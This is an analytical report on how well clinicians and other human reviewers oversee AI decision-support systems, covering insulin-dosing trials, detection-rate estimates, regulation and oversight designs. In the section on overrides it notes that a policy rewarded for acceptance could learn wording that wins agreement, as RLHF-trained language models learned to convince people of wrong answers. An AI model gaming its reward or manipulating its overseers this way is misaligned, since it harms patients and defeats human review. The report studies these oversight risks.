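Sixteen patients took part in the trial between June and October 2022. For up to five days, the physician in charge reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and either adopted or rejected them; physicians adopted 90.2%. Between the first and last 24 hours of treatment, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%), and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

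The trial had no comparison group, and many of the patients would have improved under any competent doctor. They had come into hospital because their glucose was badly controlled, they ate standard meals, and staff measured their glucose seven times a day. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for larger ones.

### A larger trial with a different algorithm

Two years later, a team with several of the same members published what looks like a follow-up trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses from either an AI system or senior physicians.

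However, the system was apparently not RL-DITR. The trial's *Study protocol* says that the dosing algorithm is XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many small decision trees, and that the system is meant to mimic senior endocrinologists. Ying and colleagues cite a different paper from 2023 for details of the algorithm. The dates also suggest that the system was not RL-DITR, since the trial began screening patients in October 2021 and the hospital installed RL-DITR only in November. The trial is good evidence about how doctors review computer-recommended insulin doses, but it should not count as a trial of reinforcement learning.

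In the AI group, physicians reviewed the system's doses for the next 24 hours on their morning rounds and chose "accept" or "reject". In the other group, three senior physicians with more than ten years' experience set the doses themselves. Treatment lasted five days. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This non-inferiority trial tested only whether the system was at most slightly worse than the physicians, and the result was within the team's preset limit of 6 points.

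No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. With 75 patients in the AI group, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The protocol provided for a second review if a patient's glucose fell below 3.0 or rose above 20 mmol/L. Two chief physicians from outside both groups would examine the recommended dose, and if they did not endorse it, the patient would leave the trial. Seven patients left the AI group early, six because they went home and one because of a sensor fault, so the chief physicians apparently never removed anyone.

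Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Because they changed only eight, the glucose results are close to a test of the algorithm on its own. Review may still have been necessary, since any one of those changes might have prevented a serious episode.

### What 752 adoptions out of 760 can mean

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, describes physicians' acceptance in this trial as notably high. Ying and colleagues also treat it as a sign that the system is useful. It may well be, but doctors who approved every dose without checking it would have produced nearly the same acceptance rate.

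Let f be the share of recommendations that are flawed, D the detection rate and F the false-rejection rate. Then

share rejected = f × D + (1 − f) × F

The trial supplies only the left-hand side, which is 8/760 or about 1.05%. If 1% of the doses were flawed and the doctors caught every one, they would have made about eight changes. If 10% were flawed and the doctors caught about one in ten, they would also have made about eight. Even if all eight rejected doses really were flawed, the detection rate could not have been higher than this:

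| Assumed share of flawed doses | Flawed doses among 760 | Highest possible detection rate | Flawed doses accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 15 | 53% | 7 |
| 5% | 38 | 21% | 30 |
| 10% | 76 | 11% | 68 |

The intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. At that rate, they would have rejected about 220 of the 760 doses even if every dose had been sound. The doctors on the insulin wards were clearly much more willing to accept recommendations. Signal detection theory predicts this when flaws are rare, but it also predicts that reviewers will then miss more of the flawed recommendations. A reviewer with the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.5) who rejects only about 1% of sound doses catches roughly a fifth of the flawed ones. Insulin doses may be easier to judge than sepsis doses, so the real figure could be higher.

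If one in ten of the accepted doses had been badly wrong, patients would probably have spent less time in the target glucose range than they did. Small errors would be harder to see, because a dose slightly too low leaves glucose a little high for a day, and the next day's dose can correct it. A rare but dangerous error could easily not occur in a trial of 75 patients.

A third explanation is that the reviewers may often have wanted to give the recommended dose anyway. They were endocrinologists, and the system had learned to copy the endocrinologists at one of the three hospitals. Most of the agreement that Sivaraman and colleagues saw with the AI Clinician was probably of this kind, and a system that imitates its reviewers should produce even more of it.

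The three adoption rates from Shanghai (77.5%, 90.2% and 98.9%) measure different things, so the increase does not necessarily show progress. The 98.9% rate is for a different algorithm, and the 77.5% rate comes from 40 plans that doctors examined specifically to rate them.

### Measurements that would separate good advice from automatic approval

The most direct check would be for specialists to review a random sample of the accepted doses without knowing where they came from. Finding no flaws in about 300 doses would suggest a flaw rate below 1%. Many objections would mean that the ward doctors had been letting errors through.

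Researchers could also have doctors write down their own dose for some patients before seeing the system's recommendation. If the two doses usually match, the high adoption rate reflects real agreement, though reviewers then have little to correct. If they often differ and the doctors still accept nearly every recommendation, the software is determining the treatment. Its recommendations might be good, so the specialists' assessment is still needed.

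The eight rejected doses could also help show whether staff were paying attention. Large corrections for clear reasons, such as a patient who had stopped eating, would be much stronger evidence of this than changes of one unit. The protocol required staff to record every deviation from the recommended dose, so these details should exist.

Hospital software can log how long a doctor spent on each recommendation and whether the doctor opened the glucose chart. A doctor who approves a recommendation within two seconds, without opening the chart, has probably not reviewed it. A longer time is only weak evidence of review, because the doctor may have been interrupted.

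If flaws are very rare, none of these measurements gives a usable detection rate. To get one, researchers have to plant errors, as in the simulation suites. On a real ward, the software would have to cancel any planted false dose before a nurse could give it.

### Kenyan clinicians and a language model's alerts

A 2026 trial in Kenya included one of these measurements and found nearly the opposite of automatic approval. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, typed their notes as usual. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checked the notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026), and the tool raised a green, yellow or red alert. According to epocrates, the clinicians chose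 which advice to adopt and patients never saw the tool.

Here the clinician decides first and the software looks for mistakes, which partly reverses the usual roles. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) call the tool a safety net in an earlier study of it, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. But the clinician still makes the final decision and has to judge whether each alert is right.

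The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have made no difference. Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans higher.

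An expert panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, the most serious kind. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000.

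Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so following bad advice can explain at most 82 of the other 716 decisions, which were unjustified. The panel thought the advice was appropriate in at least 634 of them, so most of the clinicians' errors must have been failures to act fully on a good warning.

The Kenyan adoption rate is 77% if partly following the advice counts as adoption and 19.5% if it does not. At least 289 of the decisions to follow the advice partly were unjustified, even assuming that every decision to follow it fully or ignore it was also unjustified. A hospital that recorded partial agreement as acceptance would have missed all of these unjustified decisions.

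The panel's ratings are limited because the experts judged from documents, while the clinician had met the patient and knew what the clinic could provide. The figures also cover only red alerts, where the model had already flagged a problem, so they do not describe ordinary consultations. Still, because the panel rated both the advice and the clinician's response, the data can show how often clinicians resisted the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice. The insulin trials collected no comparable data.

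### Grid operators who choose from a list

GridOptions is a tool used in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It proposes ways to reconnect lines within substations so that no part of the grid carries too much current during the next day. Its first version did not use reinforcement learning, although people often mention the tool alongside such methods for power grids. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that the tool calculates the power flows for every relevant arrangement of nine substations, then searches for good sequences of arrangements with a shortest-path algorithm. It repeats the search with many random weightings of the aims, such as low loads and few switching operations, because no single weighting is correct.

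The tool gives grid operators about 20 to 30 strategies for a day, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and the operators make every decision themselves. Because it doesn't single out one strategy, they can't override a recommendation in the usual sense. A useful log would record which strategy they chose, or that they used one of their own, and whether the grid then became overloaded.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used the tool. The operators completed every task, five or six of them with little or no help, and rated their trust in AI at a moderate 69 out of 100. The paper does not report how many strategies they accepted or rejected. The study also included no situation in which the tool proposed a poor solution, which Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing in future.

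Some researchers argue that showing reviewers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the system. This is plausible, but other experiments give reason for caution. Radiologists who received five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 repeated its wrong answer far more often than those who received one, and clinicians who saw five ranked sepsis treatments found their cases harder.

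The researchers also recorded three operators at work. Their steps matched the designers' expectations almost exactly, except that operators sometimes skipped the final view because they already knew the exact switching actions it shows. An experienced operator can reasonably do this, but in a log it would look the same as when an operator had stopped checking.

### Testing travellers at the Greek border

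When Greece reopened to tourists in 2020, it had far fewer Covid tests than visitors, so it used a reinforcement learning system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, and Eva grouped them by features such as country, age and sex. It assigned most tests to groups in which it predicted infections and some to groups with little data, then updated its estimates when the results came back, usually within two days.

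Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. No expert reviewed each selection. Border staff tested the travellers Eva selected, and a government task force used its estimates when deciding which countries' travellers needed a negative test before arrival. In the terms used for human oversight, the officials were over the loop rather than in it. The headline results measure infections found, not how often anyone departed from Eva's choices.

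This arrangement is easier to defend at a border than in intensive care. A badly chosen test wastes a swab and may miss an infection, but it does not directly injure the traveller. Results also arrived quickly, and testing little-known groups could show where the system's estimates were wrong. An auditor of a sepsis policy has neither quick results nor exploratory tests of this kind to check the policy against.

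### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Doctors who approve nearly every recommended dose get less practice at choosing one. The best-known evidence on how this may affect them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI image-recognition system marks suspicious areas on the video. It does not recommend treatment, but the doctor has to notice its mistakes, as with dose recommendations.

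*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

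Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI assistance become less attentive without it. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, this would be a negative skilling effect, but measuring one properly requires a comparison group from the same period. Their Polish study instead compared the same centres at two different times. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so fatigue or haste among doctors could explain some of the fall. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

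The examinations *with* AI give some support to this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before they had the system. The study cannot show whether the loss of attention was large enough to cancel the benefit of the AI or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

A researcher who compared only the second-period rates, 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, would wrongly conclude that AI helps doctors find more adenomas. Wang and Baiocchi warn about this mistake in trials with experienced users.

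The doctors were experienced, so a real loss of skill within three months would be somewhat surprising. A change in habits, such as waiting for the machine to draw a box around something, could happen faster and might also reverse faster. Nobody tested whether the doctors recovered after a longer period without AI. To separate the effects of skill from those of workload and patient mix, a study would need some centres that adopted the system later or not at all.

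Even this much evidence is missing for insulin. Neither Shanghai trial compared the doctors' own dosing before and after they worked with the system. The 98.9% acceptance rate doesn't rule out that doctors became worse at choosing insulin doses themselves.

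## Legal requirements and designs that keep experts reviewing

The doctors on the Shanghai insulin wards accepted 98.9% of recommendations, but that figure alone can't show how carefully they checked them. European and American rules both rely on this kind of review, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Developers and hospitals therefore have to work out how to make the review effective. Researchers have proposed several designs that might help, but they have tested some only on past records or simulated users and have not yet reported results for others.

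### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in critical infrastructure and in products such as medical devices. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

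- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (the Act uses the term automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do it. A hospital whose doctors could override every dose but never did might well satisfy the part about overriding. Awareness also offers only modest protection. In the Pakistani trial, doctors given partly flawed advice scored lower than the others, even though all had taken a course on evaluating AI output.

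Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, so the requirement doesn't cover drug doses. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Human oversight is supposed to deal with the risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

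None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in July 2026 an amending regulation postponed both dates. Its recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, mention delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review gives critical infrastructure as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A high-risk tool for grid operators would therefore have to comply about eight months before a dosing system that counts as a medical device.

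### Independent review in the United States

Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions. It must not process medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

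The latest interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version three weeks old. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose for independent review the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm.

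This information is about the algorithm in general. A doctor who knows that the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions can't check why it recommends 848 ml of fluid for the patient in front of them. It would be more useful to know how many similar patients received the recommended dose and how they fared. For Ji and colleagues' bypass patient, only six similar patients had received it.

A system like the AI Clinician probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway. The National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers how urgent a decision is, and how automated the software is, when judging whether a professional can review the basis independently. Choosing hourly doses for a patient in septic shock is urgent. Under the guidance, the FDA is also lenient towards single-recommendation software only when just one option is clinically appropriate, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA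 Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document. The AI Clinician recommends one pair of doses, though specialists disagree about the right amount.

Whether the FDA regulates software that makes insulin recommendations could depend on the type of glucose data it uses. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which makes the software that analyses them a device. The FDA would then regulate that software whether or not doctors could review its reasoning.

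### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what such rules expect of them. He also argues that these policies do harm because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe, which leads agencies to adopt systems they should have rejected and lets them avoid responsibility when things go wrong.

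Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public would then have to approve it.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends on the conditions they work under. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight often fails and may sometimes be impossible. They also warn that poor arrangements can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they identify conditions under which oversight can succeed. Reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. By this standard, a doctor who never learns that a recommended dose is based on six cases lacks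 relevant information, and more training in critical thinking would not supply it.

The experiments support part of this reply. Intensive-care physicians stopped 83% of extreme doses, while nurses in the vignette study with immediate feedback rejected only half of the wrong recommendations. People can review advice to some extent, but how well they do it depends on the task.

Green and his critics could probably agree that hospitals should test human review before relying on it. They differ more over systems whose review is untested. Green would not allow such a system into use, whereas Article 14 would allow it if the provider had made oversight possible. His criticism seems right about that gap in the law, but it is weaker as a claim about review in general, because a review process with a known and adequate detection rate would meet his own test.

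### Offering a set of near-equivalent actions

If several doses are about equally good, software can show them all and let the doctor choose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a way to learn such sets with RL. In each state, the policy keeps every action whose value is close to that of the best one:

keep a if Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × max Q(s, a′)

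where ζ is the margin the designers choose. Suppose survival counts as 100 and death as 0, and four doses have values of 90, 89, 87 and 70. With a margin of 5%, the threshold is 85.5, so the doctor sees the first three. During training, the algorithm assumes that the person will always pick the worst action in each later set, which keeps it from counting on good choices that the doctor may not make.

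The doctor can then consider information the policy lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Choosing from the list also requires some thought, although a doctor could take the top item every time.

"Near-equivalent" options can still differ in important ways. In the example, the first and third doses differ by three deaths per hundred patients. Small losses also add up over a patient's stay. If every choice loses 5% of the remaining value, 14 choices could reduce it to about 49% of the best possible value (0.95 to the power of 14). A smaller margin limits the loss but leaves the doctor with fewer options.

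Errors in the Q-values also affect the sets. All six patients who received the aggressive treatment in the bypass patient's state survived, compared with 92% of those who received the usual treatment. If these survival rates were used as the Q-values, a 5% margin would exclude the usual treatment, which is the better option, from the doctor's choices, while a 10% margin would include both.

Tang and colleagues tested the method only offline, in simulated environments and on sepsis records. No clinician chose from the sets, so the tests can't show whether a choice of doses makes reviewers more careful.

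### Recording the expert's judgement first

Another design has the doctor enter a dose before the software shows its recommendation. The doctor then keeps the first dose, adopts the recommended one or chooses another, and the software records each step. These records show how much the recommendation changed the doctor's choice and provide data for measuring automation bias.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that make people think before relying on AI, including one that required a decision before the advice appeared. In an experiment with 199 participants, the three designs, taken together, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary recommendations and explanations. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy analytical thinking. A hospital that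 introduced such a design could expect complaints, and the reviewers who most needed help might improve least.

The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study also chose a dose first, but because all of them did, their 83% detection rate doesn't show what the procedure contributed. The oncologists hardly changed their decisions after an accurate forecast, which suggests that people may hold on to a first answer even when the advice is better.

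Time is the main practical obstacle. At the pace of the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study, assessing ten patients every hour would take almost the whole hour. If the software asked for a first dose in a random tenth of cases, the extra work would fall to about five minutes an hour. The hospital would still get its measurements, but doctors would have the protection of an independent judgement only in those cases. They might also start typing the usual dose without thinking, to see the recommendation.

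### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Software can also show doctors evidence that helps them reach their own decision, without giving a recommendation. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tried this after observing six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They trained a model on sepsis records to find the 100 past patients most similar to a new one, then turned those patients' records into eight kinds of cue. Some cues highlighted the patient's typical or unusual features. Others showed the risk of an event such as death, how that risk differed between treatments, or what earlier doctors had done. For comparison, two kinds of cue mentioned or recommended a treatment plan.

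Twenty-five physicians in specialist training thought aloud while deciding on four difficult cases, three with AI cues and one without. For one patient, who probably had too much fluid, every display mentioned diuretics in some way. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered starting them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 prescribed them. Listing an option can evidently influence treatment even if the software doesn't recommend it.

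The cue for unusual features prompted closer checking. It flagged one patient's history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to hold back fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the old problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluids. They checked the evidence, as reviewers should, and reached the opposite conclusion from the one the cue suggested.

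Physicians who saw what other doctors had chosen tended to move towards common practice. One gave up a plan for diuretics after seeing that almost nobody had chosen them. In another case, all the physicians who saw that most doctors had not given vasopressors chose fluids, although fluids put the patient at risk of needing a ventilator. Nobody knows which treatment was right in either case. But a policy meant to improve on usual practice would have little effect if doctors kept returning to usual practice because they saw other doctors' choices next to its recommendations.

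The physicians most wanted concrete statistics from similar patients, which one of them called "true data". Such statistics can be as misleading as a learned policy. For two very ill patients, the best predicted outcomes came from giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, likely because past patients who received no treatment were less ill. Many physicians rejected this option. A doctor may be less inclined to question a table of past outcomes than a Q-value because the table looks more trustworthy.

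Some physicians wanted to form their own impression before seeing the unusual features, which suggests combining these cues with a procedure in which physicians judge the case first. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of the cues improved decisions. With only five or six decisions for each combination of case and display, they could describe how the cues influenced physicians but could not estimate how often.

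### Adapting when help appears

Software can learn when to offer help instead of giving everyone the same kind. A news article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes a more recent system by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. An RL agent chooses whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking and how confident the AI is. The reward can be the accuracy of the current decision or how much the person learns over time.

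The team tested it in two online experiments with 316 and 964 participants, who chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. In both experiments, participants made significantly more correct decisions with the version trained for accuracy than when they were always shown a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Few designs in this field have been shown to work in controlled experiments this large.

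The agent was much easier to train than one for a hospital would be, because the experimenters knew the right exercise programme and could reward the agent for every correct decision. In sepsis, most doses have no known right answer, so a hospital would have to train the agent on agreed test cases or on patient outcomes. It would then have a second learned policy to audit. If the dosing policy had been trained on a faulty reward, its confidence could also lead the agent to show the worst recommendations in full and withhold sounder ones.

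The same approach can direct an overseer's attention. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a policy to decide which of 32 readings from four delivery drones to highlight. Its reward is

R = −Σ w × |actual value − value the user believes| − H × number of highlights

where w is the importance of each reading. A rotor's on/off status has a weight of 100, and each highlight costs 500 per time step. Highlighting a rotor for one step is therefore worthwhile only if it spares the user more than five steps of false belief.

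An auditor could find a weakness in this formula before training. It assigns the same penalty when a user doesn't know that a rotor has failed as when a user doesn't know that it has recovered, although only the failure is dangerous. In the team's example, the policy highlighted a recovered rotor on a drone that was also flying in dangerous wind. The simulated user happened to look at the wind reading first. The policy also failed to highlight some critical situations. So far, it has guided only simulated users.

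### Routing by risk and confidence

Most proposals to save reviewers' time send them only some of the decisions. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose three routes for an RL system that manages chronic diseases such as high blood pressure:

| Route | When it applies | Example | If the clinician does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | administrative action, low risk, high confidence, typical patient | refill reminder | the system acts |
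| Review with a default | treatment near the risk threshold, or moderate confidence | standard increase in medication | the system acts after a set time |
| Decision required | high risk, low confidence or unusual patient | new type of medication | nothing happens |

The router checks both the policy's confidence and whether the patient resembles those in the training data, because a policy can be confident about a kind of patient it has never seen. Some decisions, such as starting a drug at a high dose, always go to a clinician, because a policy trained on a faulty reward may be most confident in its worst recommendations.

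In the middle route, silence counts as approval. Suppose clinicians stop 80% of the flawed medication increases they review. If they respond to only 60 of every 100 increases, they stop only 48% of the flawed ones, and the other 52% go ahead. The detection rate could be even lower in practice, because clinicians are most likely to stay silent when they are overworked, and they may then also check the cases they do answer less carefully.

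A reasonable argument for the default is that doing nothing also causes harm, since patients with high blood pressure often go for months without a needed increase in treatment. When 5% of increases are flawed, acting on silence does more good than waiting as long as a flawed increase does less than 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good (0.95/0.05). That may be true for a small, reversible change in a blood-pressure drug, but it is much less likely for insulin, where a single excessive dose can be dangerous within hours.

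Logs should record unanswered cases separately from approvals. Singh and colleagues want decisions to move towards the automatic route as the system's track record grows. If unanswered cases counted as successes, the system could be given more independence because nobody had been reviewing it. A hospital could avoid this by basing moves to the automatic route on patients' outcomes and on specialists' checks of random samples. It could also pass unanswered cases to a second clinician.

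The proposal only outlines the routing. Its simulations, which use invented patients with high blood pressure or diabetes, test how the policy learns but not whether clinicians respond in time.

### Overrides as training data

Doctors who override a recommendation reveal what they would rather do, and developers can use this to retrain the policy. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response:

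| Reason for the override | What the developers should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | the description of the patient |
| The clinician has the same information but disagrees | the reward model |
| There is no time or staff to carry out the recommendation | nothing, and leave the case out of training |
| A local protocol requires something else | the description of the workplace |
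| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | the estimate of the clinician's capability |

Their example is a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override it because they have never started a patient on it, a simple learner concludes that the drug is a poor choice and stops recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. They try to correct it by giving more weight to capable clinicians. In their basic model, the probability that a clinician prefers another action a′ to the recommendation r is

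P = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

where R is the value of an action, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β is larger for more capable clinicians.

This correction works only if the weights differ enough. Suppose all 35 hesitant clinicians override the recommendation and all 15 capable ones accept it. The model will still rank the drug below the alternative unless β is more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as high for the capable group as for the hesitant one. A low β also describes the hesitant clinicians poorly, because it implies that they choose almost at random, when in fact they all lean the same way.

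The full method therefore tries to identify overrides caused by a lack of skill and exclude them from the reward. Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns. If it classifies a justified objection as inexperience, it will discount the objection and may keep recommending something dangerous. Comparing patients' outcomes could help, but capable clinicians may treat harder cases, which is the same confounding that distorted the sepsis policies.

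Developers can also make the opposite mistake and reward acceptance itself. Suppose doctors accept the usual dose 98% of the time and a better but unfamiliar dose 60% of the time. A policy that earns reward for acceptance will learn to recommend the usual dose. If it also writes the explanations, it can learn which wording gets doctors to agree, much as RLHF taught language models to convince people of wrong answers. Doctors who accept almost everything make this worse. Singh and colleagues point out that approval from a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations contains almost no information.

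They want overrides to become rarer as recommendations come to reflect clinicians' judgement. Overrides would also become rarer if the policy had learned to make recommendations that reviewers accept, whether or not they are sound, or if the reviewers had stopped checking. A hospital could distinguish these causes by having specialists judge a random sample of cases kept out of training. The team has not yet reported any validation of the method.

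### Planted test cases

To measure a detection rate in service, a hospital needs recommendations that it knows are flawed, which it can plant. The software occasionally replaces a real recommendation with one that specialists have judged unsafe for that patient, records the doctor's response, then reveals the test and shows the real recommendation. It must block the planted dose from reaching the patient even if the doctor approves it. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards.

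Planted cases give each reviewer quick, unambiguous feedback, unlike sepsis patients' outcomes. But a hospital needs about 62 planted cases to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points. If one in every 200 recommendations is planted, a doctor who reviews 100 a day would take about four months to see that many. A hospital could measure the rate for a whole ward much sooner.

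Planting errors also changes how people review, because it makes flaws more common. In the earlier example, the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, and missing an unsafe recommendation is ten times as bad as stopping a sound one. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, the reviewer should ideally stop 38% of the unsafe ones. Adding about 316 planted errors to every 10,000 recommendations raises the unsafe share to 5% and the ideal detection rate to 63%. The hospital would then measure a detection rate of 63%, when the rate without planted errors would be 38%.

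The reviewer would also reject 12% of sound recommendations instead of 3.5%. Among the 10,000 real recommendations, the reviewer would stop about 50 more unsafe ones and about 830 more sound ones. If accepting an unsafe recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the extra rejections do more harm than the extra catches prevent. A few planted cases are therefore better than many for an ideal reviewer. If real reviewers have become far too trusting, planting more cases could still help.

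Planting faults that auditors have already found in the policy, such as moderate vasopressor doses for stable patients, would be a harder and more relevant test than planting extreme doses, which doctors are likely to notice. Even this test can't show how reviewers would respond to a kind of fault that nobody has discovered. The hospital should tell doctors in advance that it uses planted cases, because finding one unexpectedly could damage their trust in both the software and the hospital.

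### Estimating a detection rate from override logs

Hospitals that don't want to deceive their doctors can get an estimate from ordinary logs. The record format in *Learning from Disagreement* is a good starting point. It includes the patient's state, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, what the clinician did instead, the clinician's identity and workplace, and the patient's outcome. A hospital using the three routes would have to add a category for no response.

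Specialists then review samples of both the overridden and the accepted recommendations, without knowing which are which. Suppose a log contains 10,000 recommendations, of which doctors overrode 300. The specialists read all 300 and consider 60 flawed. They also read 500 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations and find five flawed, or 1%, which implies that doctors accepted about 97 flawed recommendations. The estimated detection rate is 60/(60 + 97), or 38%. The doctors also rejected 240 of about 9,840 sound recommendations, a false-rejection rate of 2.4%.

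The estimated detection rate is rough because it depends on only five cases. The 95% confidence interval for the flaw rate among accepted recommendations is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 21% to 66%. Reading more of the accepted recommendations would narrow this range, and the specialists have already read all the overrides. The flaws that reviewers missed are all among the recommendations they accepted, although most hospitals would start with the overrides because somebody objected in those cases.
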